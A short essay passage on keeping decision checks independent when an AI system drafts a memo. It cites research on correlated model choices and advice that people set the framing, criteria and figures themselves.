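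Checks are harder to keep independent when an AI system drafts the memo. Within a minute, the same system could answer the twelve questions, invent a plausible dissenting view, choose the criteria and propose the ratings. The file would look thorough, but any slant in the memo could recur in every check. Using a model from another supplier may not solve this. In Ge and colleagues' study, the choices of leading models of the same type correlated above 0.8, even when the models came from different companies.

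The World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that people can remain in the approval loop while disappearing from the "framing loop". It advises leaders to question the problem and consider other framings before AI narrows the options. This is a practitioner's advice, and the article does not test it, but it suggests which steps the company should keep away from the drafter. People could choose the benchmark, the criteria and the default before the system starts writing. A short program, rather than a language model, could restate the outcomes by taking the figures from the analysts' file and printing both the jobs kept and the jobs cut, in wording that the drafter cannot change.
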